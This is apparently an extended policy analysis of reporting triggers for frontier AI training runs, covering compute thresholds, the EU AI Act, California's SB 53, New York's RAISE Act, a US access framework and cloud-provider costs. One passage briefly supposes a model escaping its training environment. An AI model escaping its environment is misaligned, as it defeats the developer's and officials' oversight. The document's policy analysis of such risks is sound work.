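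The opposite mistake is likely during reinforcement learning. The model spends much of that stage producing practice answers, which looks like inference to an outside observer, so a provider might stop counting when pre-training ends, even though EU law includes post-training in the total. If a run crosses the threshold only during post-training, the developer's own count may be the only one that shows the crossing.

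### When someone discovers the crossing late

A developer may find on day 75 that its count omitted a second cluster and that the run passed the threshold three weeks earlier. A cloud provider may believe for months that a customer is serving a chatbot when it is actually training a model. The rule has to specify what happens in these cases, and the 2024 proposal shows how easy it is to set the deadlines badly.

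It gave providers 15 days from the moment they learned of a transaction. A provider that discovered the example run on day 80 could wait until day 95 to report it, after training had ended. For hardware rented through a foreign reseller, the deadlines could conflict. The reseller had 15 days from its own discovery to inform the American provider, but the provider had to file within 30 days of the transaction. If the reseller learned of the transaction 40 days after it occurred, the provider's deadline had passed before the reseller could inform it.

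A late notice should be due much sooner than an ordinary one, perhaps within three days of discovery, because the run may be nearly over. It should give the dates of the crossing and the discovery, and include the records that explain the gap. The developer can correct the compute total afterwards.

If the deadline starts when a developer discovers that it has crossed the threshold, developers who check less often can take longer to report. A developer that checks its total once a month could cross the threshold on the second day of the month, discover it four weeks later and still file on time. The rule should therefore require a daily total for any run that could reach the threshold and treat a missing total as a breach. Developers would then correct honest counting errors, but they could not use ignorance as an excuse if they had kept no count.

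## Reporting after the run has finished

When the crossing notice for 10^26 FLOP is due, the example run has only 17 days left. A drafter could instead require the report when the run ends, so that the developer can describe a finished model. Several current laws tie reports to the model's release, which may come months after training ends.

### What only a late report can contain

Once training ends, the developer can report the total compute instead of a forecast. For the example run, a single figure would replace the planning notice's range of 7.7 × 10^25 to 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues list perfect accuracy as the advantage of notice at this stage, but they also warn that every count is an approximation, because chip drivers and the software that prepares the code for the chips affect the result. A completion report should therefore still state the counting method and a margin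 of error.

The developer can also report test results for the finished model. These are useful only if officials know which version the developer tested, because a few more days of post-training can change a model's behaviour. A report could include a digital fingerprint of the tested version, a short code computed from the model's parameter file. If the released model's fingerprint differs, officials know the developer changed the model after the tests.

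Safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests, are often finished only after training. A developer can describe its planned safeguards in an earlier notice, but officials cannot test them yet.

A completion report can also list where the weights are stored and who can copy them at each place. During training, most copies stay in the training cluster and its backups. Afterwards, the developer copies the weights to the servers that run the model for staff, then perhaps to a cloud provider that will serve customers. Officials can use the list to see where a theft could happen and whether the developer could still withdraw the model.

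### Three dates that could count as the end

"The end of training" can mean the end of pre-training or the end of post-training, and some rules tie reporting to the model's release instead. Suppose the 90-day example run consists of 75 days of pre-training and 15 of post-training. The table adds invented dates for the events after training.

| Event | Date | Day | Training compute so far |
|---|---|---|---|
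| Pre-training ends | 15 August | 75 | 1.3 × 10^26 |
| Post-training ends | 30 August | 90 | 1.5 × 10^26 |
| Staff start using the model in their work | 10 September | 101 | 1.5 × 10^26 |
| Selected partners get access | 1 November | 153 | 1.5 × 10^26 |
| Public release | 1 December | 183 | 1.5 × 10^26 |

A report on 15 August would leave out a sixth of the compute. For a smaller run, that could decide whether the developer has to report at all. With 35,000 chips instead of 50,000, the run would have used 9.0 × 10^25 FLOP by the end of pre-training and 1.1 × 10^26 by the end of the run. Erben and colleagues avoid this problem by recommending that the developer follow its initial notice with a detailed report when training is complete and another when it has finalised the model.

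In this example, 93 days pass between the end of post-training and the public release, longer than the run took. Staff use the model for 82 of those days. They might use it to write code, run experiments or produce training data for the next model, perhaps with fewer safeguards than customers will get. The July break-in at Hugging Face, which involved an internal research model, showed that a model can do damage without being on sale. If the developer keeps its best model for its own use, a report triggered by release would never be due.

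### The EU's file on every model

Article 53(1)(a) of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to draw up technical documentation, whether or not the model poses systemic risk. According to Erben and colleagues, the contents specified in Annex XI include the computational resources used for training (for example, the number of floating-point operations), the training time, and the known or estimated energy consumption.

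This duty applies to much smaller models than the duty to notify does. According to the European Commission's FAQ, a model that can generate language, images or video usually counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP, a hundredth of the threshold for systemic risk. Developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence may be exempt, unless the model poses systemic risk.

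The developer keeps this documentation and gives it to the AI Office on request. Article 53 therefore requires the developer to record a final compute figure but sets no date by which officials must see it. Suppose the example run had gone slowly and finished at 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP instead of the 1.5 × 10^26 in the developer's notice of 4 May. The developer would have to put the lower figure in its file, but the AI Office might learn of it only by asking. A drafter could fix this by requiring the developer to send the compute figures within two weeks of the end of post-training.

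### California's report at release

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that never became law, would have required developers to put safety protocols in place before they started training, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. Its narrower successor, SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025. SB 53's main duties are already in effect, as the National Law Review explains, and the duty that applies to each new model begins when the model is released.

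*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model and has used or "intends to use" enough compute to meet the law's threshold of 10^26 operations. The law therefore covers the developer of the example run from 1 June, 58 days before the run passes that threshold. A company planning its first such run is not covered until training begins.

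The definition takes account of intention, but it does not require developers to give notice of a planned run. It mainly affects large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, including their affiliates' revenue. They must publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights and manage catastrophic risk from internal use. Officials can read the framework during a run, but it need not mention that run.

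The developer's first public document about a particular model is a transparency report, due "before, or concurrently with" its deployment. The report must give the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and say how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer could meet these requirements without disclosing how much compute it used, when training ended or where it keeps the weights. It could also publish the report on release, which would give officials no time to act on it.

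Under the law, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party, so use by its own staff does not count. Giving outsiders access mainly to develop or evaluate the model does not count either. In the example, the report's due date depends on what the selected partners do with the model from 1 November. If they only test it, the developer can wait until 1 December to report. If they use it to find weaknesses in their own software, the report is probably due on 1 November.

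SB 53 partly covers the gap before release. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. If the developer of the example run files on the first day of each quarter, its 1 October summary could cover the new model, 21 days after staff started using it. If it files in March, June, September and December, the first summary to cover that use would arrive on the day of the public release.

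These summaries describe risk, and developers do not have to report in them that a run has ended. Developers with less than $500 million in revenue do not have to send them, so a newcomer with rich investors could train a model on 50,000 rented chips and use it internally for months without sending a summary.

The law requires a frontier developer to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, but theft of the model's weights counts as one only if it results in death or bodily injury. So a thief could hold a copy of the finished model for a long time without the developer having to tell the state, unless the theft led to some other reportable harm.

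The law also does not require a developer to publish a release report for a capable model trained with less compute than the 10^26 threshold. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the law's definitions each year and must consider, among other factors, whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply.

### New York's version

New York adopted nearly the same rules. Its governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and an amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The original act covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million in compute. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) says the amendment replaced much of the text with California's and adopted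 California's definition of a covered model.

The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires the same release report as California, again without a compute figure. It also requires summaries of risk from internal use every three months, but a new office in the Department of Financial Services must agree to any other schedule. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, instead of California's 15 days.

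The main addition is registration. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, even in part, unless it has filed a disclosure statement with the office. Registration opened in November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), and companies must register by 1 January.

The statement identifies the company, its offices, its main owners and three contact people. It lists no models or training runs, so it does not serve as a planning notice, even though the rule applies to development as well as deployment. The developer renews the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes or the model gets a new owner. An official who consulted the register on 1 June would learn whom to call about the example run, but not that the run had begun.

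The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier models, and describes all three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

### Federal access before release

The federal government relies on a voluntary arrangement. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to design a framework with developers. Under the framework, a developer can give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The section of the order that calls for the framework cannot be used to create a mandatory licence.

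Under the order, government access can begin up to 30 days before a model's release to partners. News reports often simplify this timing. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026), for instance, describes previews before models reach the public. In the example, government access could begin on 2 October, 60 days before the public release. By then, staff would have used the model for 22 days. Because the 30 days are a maximum, a developer could offer two days and still comply with the order.

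According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a note from a lobbying firm, an earlier draft from May allowed up to 90 days of access, and some industry officials wanted 14. In the example, 90 days of access could have started on 3 August, before pre-training had finished. With 14 days, it would have started on 18 October.

The framework has no compute threshold. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models it covers, using classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks or defend against them. It can therefore cover a very capable model that falls outside the state laws because it was trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. Developers can ask whether a model still under development is covered, so some may contact the government during training. But a developer cannot tell from its own compute records whether its model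 is covered, and the tests might not identify a model that is dangerous only in biology.

CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the administration finalised the framework in August but had not released it by 10 September. Conner found that it was still unpublished in mid-October and that questions remained about which models it covers. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether participating developers have to report their final compute or the date training ended.

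The next table applies each rule to the finished model in the example.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | When the information arrives | Final compute included? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU technical documentation | In force | When the AI Office asks | Yes |
| SB 53 release report | In force | 1 November or 1 December | No |
| SB 53 summary of risk from internal use | In force | Within three months of 10 September, on a quarterly schedule | No |
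| RAISE Act, as amended | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Much as in California | No |
| US federal framework | Voluntary and unpublished | From 2 October at the earliest | Unknown |

None of the five requires the developer to tell officials on 30 August that it has finished a model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP.

### Reasons to wait

Late reporting has advantages. Completion reports don't cover runs that the developer later cancels, so officials can spend their time on models that exist. Nobody has to define what counts as a plan or establish what an executive knew at a given time. There may also be less paperwork, since California and New York both let a developer put the required information in the technical document it already publishes with a new model.

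Waiting should also reduce the number of companies that file, because some planned runs never happen or end below the threshold. At 10^26 FLOP the reduction may be small, because the Commerce Department expected no more than 15 companies to exceed its thresholds in 2024. There could be many more filings at 10^25 FLOP, where Erben and colleagues' forecasts for the year to August 2026 ranged from 25 models to about 2,000. With totals that uncertain, the choice of threshold probably affects the workload more than the choice of date.

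A rule that avoids false alarms in this way can also miss real problems. OpenAI abandoned the model that reached the internet in September before finishing it, so the company would have had nothing to file under a rule that required reports only on completed models. A completion report should therefore be due whenever a run above the threshold stops for good, even if the developer abandons it, and should state why the run stopped.

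### Harms that a completion report can still help prevent

Erben and colleagues judge completion "too late for preventive governance" in their table of development stages. They wrote as outside experts, and the European Commission has not adopted their view. In their introduction, however, they describe preventive governance as oversight before deployment. A report on 30 August is early enough by that standard, because no partner will have the model for another 63 days. They apply a stricter standard in the table, where even the first day of training counts as late because the developer has already committed major resources.

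The stricter view is right that a report filed after the run comes too late to prevent harm during training. If someone steals a checkpoint on day 40, or a model escapes its training environment, a report on day 90 can only help officials investigate. It is also too late to help a government that wants to prevent certain models from being trained.

A report after the run can still come before customers misuse the model, because nobody outside the company can use it to write malware or plan an attack until the developer gives them access. A report at the end of post-training would leave time for a 30-day government evaluation before the developer's partners get access, plus about a month to fix any problems. For harms that grow slowly with the number of users, such as dependence on a chatbot, even a report on the day of release may be early enough, unless the developer publishes the weights.

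For internal use, the deadline determines whether the report arrives before staff start using the model. If the developer of the example run had two weeks to file after post-training, its report could arrive on 13 September, three days after staff began using the model. With a seven-day deadline, the report would arrive by 6 September, four days before they began. That is enough time to check who will have access and how the company will monitor them, but not to evaluate the model.

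A safer rule would require the report within seven days of the end of post-training and at least a set number of days before anyone outside the development team uses the model. If officials want to test models before staff start working with them, that waiting period might have to be 30 days. In the example, staff would then have to wait until at least 29 September, even if the developer filed its report on the day training ended. Companies would probably resist this delay, because their own engineers are often among the first to benefit from a new model.

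New York may be able to try a version of this without a new law, because its amended act lets the office consider additional reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. The office could start by asking registered developers for the date each run ended, the final compute, and the date staff first used the model.

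## What each timing makes companies monitor, and what it costs

A developer could send New York the end date and final compute of a run in a few minutes if it had kept the records. Filing usually takes less work than the ongoing monitoring a company needs to know when to file and what to report. How much monitoring it needs, and of what, depends on the trigger.

| Trigger | Developer | Cloud provider | Ordinary cloud customer |
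|---|---|---|---|
| Planning notice | Forecasts the compute of each large run and updates the forecast when plans change | Asks about large bookings and keeps the answers | Usually does nothing, but answers a question if it books enough linked chips |
| Crossing notice | Totals the compute of each run that could reach the threshold, every day | Totals the use of every account that could reach the threshold, and links accounts with the same owner | Has its use counted, and answers questions if the total is high |
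| Completion report | Keeps logs and test results until the run ends | Keeps usage records until the job ends | Usually does nothing |

Daily totals add little work for developers. Idle chips waste money, so the developer of the example run will already be recording how many chips are working and how hard. A short program could turn those records into 90 daily totals. A forecast takes more effort because it requires people who know the model's design, the data and the hardware schedule.

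The EU requires both kinds of work, but rarely for the same run, because continuous counting is mostly for runs that the developer expects to stay just below the threshold.

Keeping logs for a completion report is cheap too. If the developer stores ten readings a second from each of its 50,000 chips, at eight bytes a reading, the logs take up about 31 terabytes over 90 days, a modest amount for a company that can afford the run. But someone has to decide at the start which logs to keep. A cloud provider that normally deletes detailed usage data after a month would have to identify its large customers early, even if no report is due until their jobs end.

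### Watching accounts or asking customers

A crossing rule is much harder on cloud providers because they don't know in advance which accounts will cross the threshold. The invented provider has 200 accounts above the chip-hour floor, five of which are training large models. Under a crossing rule, it would calculate 73,000 daily totals a year and might file five notices. It might file the same five under a planning rule, but it would only have to ask each of the 200 customers one question when they booked their chips.

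Providers can easily calculate compute totals from the billing records that Heim and colleagues describe. A provider needs other data to learn what a customer is using the compute for, and that data is harder to get and easier for the customer to disguise.

Most of the expense is staff time spent deciding what a high total means. If an employee spent two days on each of the 200 accounts, the work would take 3,200 hours a year and cost about $378,000 at $118 an hour, the rate the US Commerce Department uses for a manager. Writing the five notices would take less than two hours at 20 minutes each, the time the department assumes for a report on a training run.

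Under a planning rule, providers avoid most of this work by trusting what customers declare. A customer could book 50,000 linked chips, say it will train twenty small models, and then train one large one. If the provider never looks at the account again, the customer faces no consequences for the false answer. Heim and colleagues suggest matching the effort to the risk, with spot checks for less risky activities and continuous monitoring for riskier ones. That seems sensible for customers who have booked enough chips for a large run but say they are not planning one.

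### What the US government expected reporting to cost

In its September 2024 Federal Register notice, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) estimated that quarterly reports from developers and owners of large clusters would take 5,000 hours a year in total. For 15 companies, the most BIS expected to report, that is about 333 hours each, or 83 hours per quarterly filing. BIS did not say how much of this time was for the first short email and how much was for answering the questions that followed.

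These costs are tiny compared with the cost of training. The Commerce Department's hourly rates, which include overheads, are $118 for a manager and $157 for a lawyer, so 5,000 hours would cost between $590,000 and $785,000. The example run uses 108 million H100-hours, which would cost $216 million for the chips alone at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce had complained that each report would need several kinds of specialist, and BIS's estimate may well be too low. But even if the true cost were ten times as high, all the companies together would spend less than 4% of the cost of that one run.

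The department was far less certain about the cost of its January 2024 proposal, which would have made cloud providers report. It estimated in the Federal Register notice that the rule would cost between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The range is wide mainly because the department did not know whether the rule would affect 25 companies or 1,837.

Very little of this money would have paid for reports on training runs. In the high estimate, about 84% would have gone to checking the identities of foreign customers and updating the procedures for doing so. Another 9%, or $15.2 million, would have gone to processing reports, including paperwork about foreign resellers. The department estimated that each company with such reports to process would spend between 28 and 80 hours a year on them, at a cost of roughly $4,100 to $11,000.

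The department's estimate counts the 20 minutes it takes to write a report, but none of its seven items covers the software or staff needed to find the training runs that must be reported. Yet the draft text, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), required each provider to describe its detection tools and update the description every year. For the provider with 200 large accounts, finding these runs could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

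The department also seems to have made a mistake in estimating its own costs. It expected to spend $409,200 reviewing 500 notifications, with two officials each spending ten hours on every notification at $102.30 an hour. That works out to about $1.02 million.

### The industry's objections

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024) asked the department to withdraw the January proposal. Its members include cloud providers, data centres, web hosts and companies that register internet addresses, and most of them are small or medium-sized. They thought the official figures were far too low.

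| Task | Department's estimate | Coalition's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Set up identity checks | 80 hours, or $9,440 | At least a year of engineering and over $1 million for a smaller company |
| Check one customer | 20 minutes, or $39 | $500 to $4,500, based on banks |
| New accounts to check | 100 to 1,000 a year for each provider | Potentially every new account |
| Report a training run | 20 minutes | None given |

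The figure for checking one customer comes from a 2022 survey of global banks, in which a single review took between 31 and 210 days. Banks have to look for money laundering, so the figure is a poor guide to what a web host would spend on checking someone who wants to start a blog. It is more useful for a customer that wants 50,000 chips, because Heim and colleagues recommend that providers consider bank-style checks for such customers. Very few customers are that large, and checking five at $4,500 each would cost $22,500.

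The set-up cost is more worrying. The figure is one member's estimate, and that member had an interest in a high number, but 80 hours does look too short. According to the Internet Infrastructure Coalition, many companies collect only what they need for payments and invoices, so they would have to redesign their sign-up process, hire a verification company and store sensitive documents securely for years.

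The coalition's best argument is that although the proposal covered only foreign customers, providers would have had to check everyone to find out who was foreign. An American who wanted cloud storage for family photos might have had to prove their identity because of a rule partly meant to find foreign AI developers. It is debatable whether the proposal covered such services, because its definition of cloud infrastructure was vague. This burden comes from the identity checks, however, and a rule that applied only to large amounts of computing would avoid most of it.

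The coalition also objected that providers cannot monitor what customers run on their servers and lack the staff to judge whether an AI model is dangerous. It said that, to be safe, providers would have to report every foreign customer that used any AI model. This objection is strong against the January proposal, which had no compute threshold, but weaker against a rule with a threshold. A provider can see from its bills that a customer has used 14 million chip-hours without knowing what the customer did with them.

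A drafter could also use the chip-hour floor to exempt most of the coalition's members. At a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, a provider with fewer than about 650 H100s would not have to monitor runs or question customers, although a very long run or one split among several small providers could escape monitoring.

### What customers would pay for

When a cloud provider has to report, its customers have to do some of the work. For example, a research institute might rent 700 H100s for 90 days to run climate simulations. That is about 1.5 million chip-hours, just enough to pass the floor for 10^25 FLOP. At 40% utilisation the institute would perform only about 2.2 × 10^24 operations, a fifth of the threshold, and it isn't training a model. The provider would still have to ask what the chips were for, and the institute would have to answer.

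The coalition wanted providers to be able to rely on such answers. It pointed to a federal rule that lets television distributors accept certificates from programme makers unless they know, or should know, that a certificate is false. This would limit the institute's work to a short form. It would also make a crossing rule depend on customers' honesty, much as a planning rule does, although the provider would still have usage records that might contradict a false certificate. Heim and colleagues would collect declarations and then check them against the pattern of use.

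Customers would also see new contract terms. A provider needs permission to collect detailed hardware readings and pass information to the government, and it may want the customer to promise to report any change of plan. The January proposal also required a provider to suspend a foreign reseller that failed to fix a breach of the reporting rules, so the reseller's other customers could have lost service because of a training run they had nothing to do with.

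Delays could cost developers far more than the paperwork. Heim and colleagues suggest that a provider could refuse access to a large cluster until the developer proves it has notified the government. If that held up the example run for a week and the provider couldn't rent the chips to someone else, 50,000 chips would stand idle for 8.4 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, the loss would be $16.8 million, more than 20 times the cost of BIS's 5,000 hours. The regulator can largely prevent this by issuing an automatic receipt as soon as the developer files. A provider that suspends a job midway to investigate a suspicious total could cause a similar loss, so the rule should let training continue while the customer answers questions.

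Heavy penalties make providers more likely to cause these delays. The maximum civil penalty for breaching the January proposal, according to AGORA, is $250,000 before adjustment for inflation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. If the developer of the example run rented its chips for $216 million, the provider could owe $432 million for failing to report, whereas a developer that broke the September proposal faced a fine of no more than $10,000. Providers would therefore have had good reason to report any large booking they were unsure about, and the government would have received many more reports than there were training runs.

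Some foreign customers might have left American providers. Crowell & Moring's *Who IaaS Your Foreign Customer* describes a concern that these providers would be at a competitive disadvantage because US allies had not announced similar identity checks. The risk is real for ordinary hosting, which customers can buy in many countries. A developer that needs 50,000 linked chips has fewer alternatives, but it also spends enough to make moving worthwhile. Heim and colleagues think common international rules would be the best protection against customers leaving.

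### How many companies a narrow rule would reach

Heim and colleagues argue that a well-designed rule would spare almost all of these customers. Training a frontier model, one that matches or exceeds today's most advanced systems, takes so many chips that only a few companies can do it, so each provider could ignore nearly all its accounts and look closely at a handful. Their argument concerns customers whose workloads cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars or more, and they did not defend the January proposal's checks on every foreign customer.

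Whether this still holds depends on the threshold. At $2 per chip-hour, a customer would have to spend about $28 million to pass the chip-hour floor for 10^26 FLOP, which is within the range the paper describes. Passing the floor for 10^25 would take only $2.8 million, which many companies and research institutes that have never trained a frontier model could spend in a few months. Newer chips do more work per hour, so more customers will also tend to be able to reach a fixed threshold over time.

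The number of models supports the same conclusion, although nobody outside the companies has an exact count because developers do not have to publish their training compute. Bertuzzi expected tens of models above 10^25 FLOP, which fits the lower part of the range that Erben and colleagues forecast, from 25 to about 2,000. Probably only a few models are above 10^26 FLOP so far, since most of the Claude models released in 2026 fell below it, but the number is uncertain.

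These are counts of models. Fewer companies would have to report, since one developer can train several models. If 60 models passed 10^25 FLOP in a year and each developer had trained three of them, 20 companies would file. That is more than the 15 BIS allowed for at the higher threshold, but still manageable. At BIS's implied 333 hours per company, the reports would take about 6,700 hours a year. The argument for a narrow rule therefore still holds at 10^25 if developers do the reporting. It is much weaker for cloud providers, which would have to screen every customer that could reach the threshold to find the few that do.

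A drafter who wants the lower threshold can reduce the burden in other ways. A revenue minimum like California's would exempt small companies, but also well-funded newcomers. The drafter could also require cloud providers to keep usage records and produce them on request, instead of reporting every crossing, which would remove most of the questions to customers.

The regulator's workload varies even more than the companies'. If two officials spent ten hours each on every notice, as the Commerce Department assumed, 25 models would take 500 hours a year, about a quarter of one person's time. Two thousand models would take 40,000 hours, the work of roughly 20 full-time staff. Heim and colleagues recommend reviewing the threshold constantly as training becomes more efficient. They also say that data on use below the threshold could help identify customers who split a run among several providers.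 However, collecting that data would affect many of the customers a narrow rule is meant to leave alone.

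## Runs without a clear start, size or end

The example run has a start date, a planned size and an end date, and every trigger relies on at least one of them. In much AI development, these are less clear. A developer may update a released model every month, add post-training long after the main run, or start from another company's model. Officials need to know which computation belongs to which model before they can apply any trigger to such work.

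### What counts toward the total

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a developer should generally count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. The table shows how this works for the main kinds of computation.

| Computation | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and post-training | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data (training data produced by an AI model) | Yes, including samples the developer discards |
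| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training other models whose weights the developer merges into this one or uses as a starting point | Yes |
| Training the parent model in distillation, where a new model learns from the parent's outputs | No |
| Training a reward model, which scores answers during reinforcement learning | No |
| Evaluations and red-teaming | No |
| Failed experiments, and research that only teaches the staff something | No |

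The rule on discarded samples can determine whether a developer has to report. Suppose a developer trains a model with 50 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens, which takes 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP. One trillion of those tokens come from a private model with one trillion parameters. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so generating these took 2 × 10^24 FLOP. If the developer kept only one sample in five, it generated 5 trillion tokens in all, using 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP. The new model's total is then 1.15 × 10^25 FLOP, above the EU threshold. If only the kept samples counted, the total would be 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, below the threshold.

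The distilled model's compute total excludes the compute used to train the larger model, even if that run took 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. A distilled model can therefore fall below the threshold when much of its ability comes from a run far above it.

Synthetic data also makes it harder to say when to start counting compute. The developer may generate the data months before training, with no particular model in mind. The new model's total then jumps to about 10^25 FLOP on the day the developer decides to use the data, before training has begun.

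Some companies wanted the Commission to leave synthetic data out of the compute count. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry comment on the 2025 draft of the guidelines, argues that the compute used to generate synthetic data has no direct connection to the data in the final training set. According to the comment, developers rarely use a whole synthetic dataset for training, and they cannot technically isolate the compute used to generate the part they keep.

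Counting discarded samples partly answers this objection, because a developer that counts everything it generated does not have to trace individual samples. But the line between discarded samples and failed experiments is still vague. If the developer in the example threw away its first 4 trillion tokens as a failed experiment, it could report 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, but if it filtered out the same number of tokens one sample at a time, it would have to report 1.15 × 10^25 FLOP. A drafter could remove this discrepancy by making developers log the compute of each data-generation job and count the whole job toward every model that trains on any of its output. Some data would then count more than once, but officials could check the figures.

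### A model with monthly updates

The European Commission treats a model as the same model from the start of its large pre-training run onward. The compute for everything the developer later does to it, before or after release, adds to one total. A new large pre-training run normally starts a new total, unless the developer begins with the old weights, in which case the compute used to train them still counts.

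Suppose a developer releases a model in January after using 7.0 × 10^24 FLOP. From February, it updates the model every month, using 4.0 × 10^23 FLOP each time. The total passes 10^25 during the eighth update, in September.

| Trigger | When the developer reports |
|---|---|
| Planning notice | Never, if the rule considers each run separately, because every update is far below the threshold |
| Foreknowledge trigger | January, if the developer has already planned a year of updates, or August, if it approves them one at a time |
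| Crossing notice | Within two weeks of the crossing in September |
| Completion report | Every month, if each update counts as a run, or never, if the report waits for development to end |

The September update is no larger than the ones before it, and the model may hardly change that month. Customers have been using the model since January. Officials would learn from a crossing notice that many small updates had together passed the threshold, but not which of them mattered.

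The foreknowledge trigger can give much earlier notice, but developers can delay notifying by planning only a month ahead. A drafter could prevent this by requiring developers to forecast the next 12 months of updates when they release a model. In this example, the forecast would come to 1.18 × 10^25 FLOP, so the developer would have to notify eight months before crossing the threshold.

Large developers may already work this way. In the comments on backslashN's post, Nesov guesses from published training curves that OpenAI and Anthropic continue pre-training existing models. If so, one pre-training run can produce several releases and have no obvious end.

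Reporting every update would create a lot of paperwork. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act* argues against even updating a model's documentation for each new version, because this could discourage small safety improvements. A rule could instead require a new report only after the total has grown by, say, 10%. In the example, the developer would at first report after every second update.

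A developer might also try to restart the count by distilling its old model into a new one. The guidelines are unclear on whether this works. They mention distillation as a technique that makes it hard to tell where a model begins and ends, and they treat the developer's later work as part of the same model. But they also exclude the old model's training compute, even when the old and new models count as the same model. A drafter who wants one continuing total should say that distilling one's own model does not reset it.

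### Post-training after the main run

Post-training can take a model over the threshold within days, as with the run of 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP that an extra stage pushed past 10^25. The same can happen at the 10^26 threshold. Suppose a developer finishes pre-training at 9.0 × 10^25 FLOP and releases the model, then decides three months later to add 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning. Neither stage reaches 10^26 FLOP, but the model's total is 1.1 × 10^26.

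If the threshold applied to each stage separately, no planning notice would be due. If it applied to the cumulative total, the notice would be due once the developer approved the second stage. On the example cluster, that stage would take about 12 days, and the total would pass the threshold after about six. A crossing notice with a two-week deadline could arrive eight days after the stage ended, and a completion report due within seven days would arrive slightly earlier. For a late stage this short, only a notice based on the developer's plans or knowledge gives officials time to act before the stage ends.

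The total can also understate how much post-training changes a model. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a summary of Kaplan's article, gives figures for a general index of capability and for pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before post-training. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model (about 0.876 against 0.902) but also a lower index score (137 against 149).

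These figures show that models can look almost identical at the end of pre-training and differ considerably in ability after later training. A developer whose total compute stays just below the threshold could therefore make a large improvement without having to report it. The figures do not show how much compute the later training used.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points out that a model can become more capable without further training when its developer connects it to tools and a persistent memory. This adds nothing to training compute, and neither does extra computation when the model answers, so no reporting trigger based on a training run would apply to either.

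### A model built on another company's weights

When one company modifies another's model, the training compute is split between two developers. As a guide, the European Commission treats the modifying company as the developer of the modified version if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If the original poses systemic risk, the new developer must notify the Commission, which presumes that the modified version poses systemic risk too.

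The Commission chose a share instead of a fixed amount because training a large model on a given amount of extra data takes more compute than training a small one on it. It acknowledges that few modifications now reach a third, but expects that more will in future.

If the company does not know the original model's compute and cannot estimate it, the limit is instead a third of the relevant legal threshold. That is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for other general-purpose models.

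Suppose the developer of the example run publishes its weights, and another company trains the model further on 10,000 H100s at 40% utilisation. If the company knows that the original run took 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, its limit is about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which it would reach after 150 days. If it doesn't know, it would reach its limit after ten days. The company therefore has good reason to find out the original figure, but developers often keep it secret. The company might be able to estimate it from the number of parameters and tokens, if the developer has published both.

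A limit of 5 × 10^25 FLOP is also very high, because the company could use four times the compute that makes a new model notifiable without having to report. If three companies in turn each added 30% to the compute used to train the model they received, the total would reach 2.2 times the original, and none of them would count as the model's developer.

Another gap affects models just below the threshold. Suppose the original model took 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP. If its own developer adds 20%, the total reaches 1.08 × 10^25 and the developer must notify. If another company adds the same amount, it stays below one third of the original compute and does not become the developer, so apparently nobody has to notify. If that company added 40% instead, it would become the developer. It would then have to count the original compute as well, because it started from those weights, and notify a total of 1.26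 × 10^25.

The draft guidelines would have closed this gap by adding the original model's compute to that of any modification. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act* opposed this, partly because a small company could become responsible for a model with systemic risk after a tiny change. It also warned that companies might avoid minor safety fixes to stay below the threshold. Both objections are reasonable against the full set of duties, which include evaluations and security, but weaker against a short notice naming the original model and the compute added to it.

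Whichever trigger is used, only the modifying company can report reliably. The original developer may not know about the modification, and a cloud provider sees only the additional computation. If a customer fine-tunes a model through the original developer's own service, however, that work might count toward the original developer's total, because the Commission considers control of the weights an important factor in deciding who made the modification.

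### Capable models below 10^26

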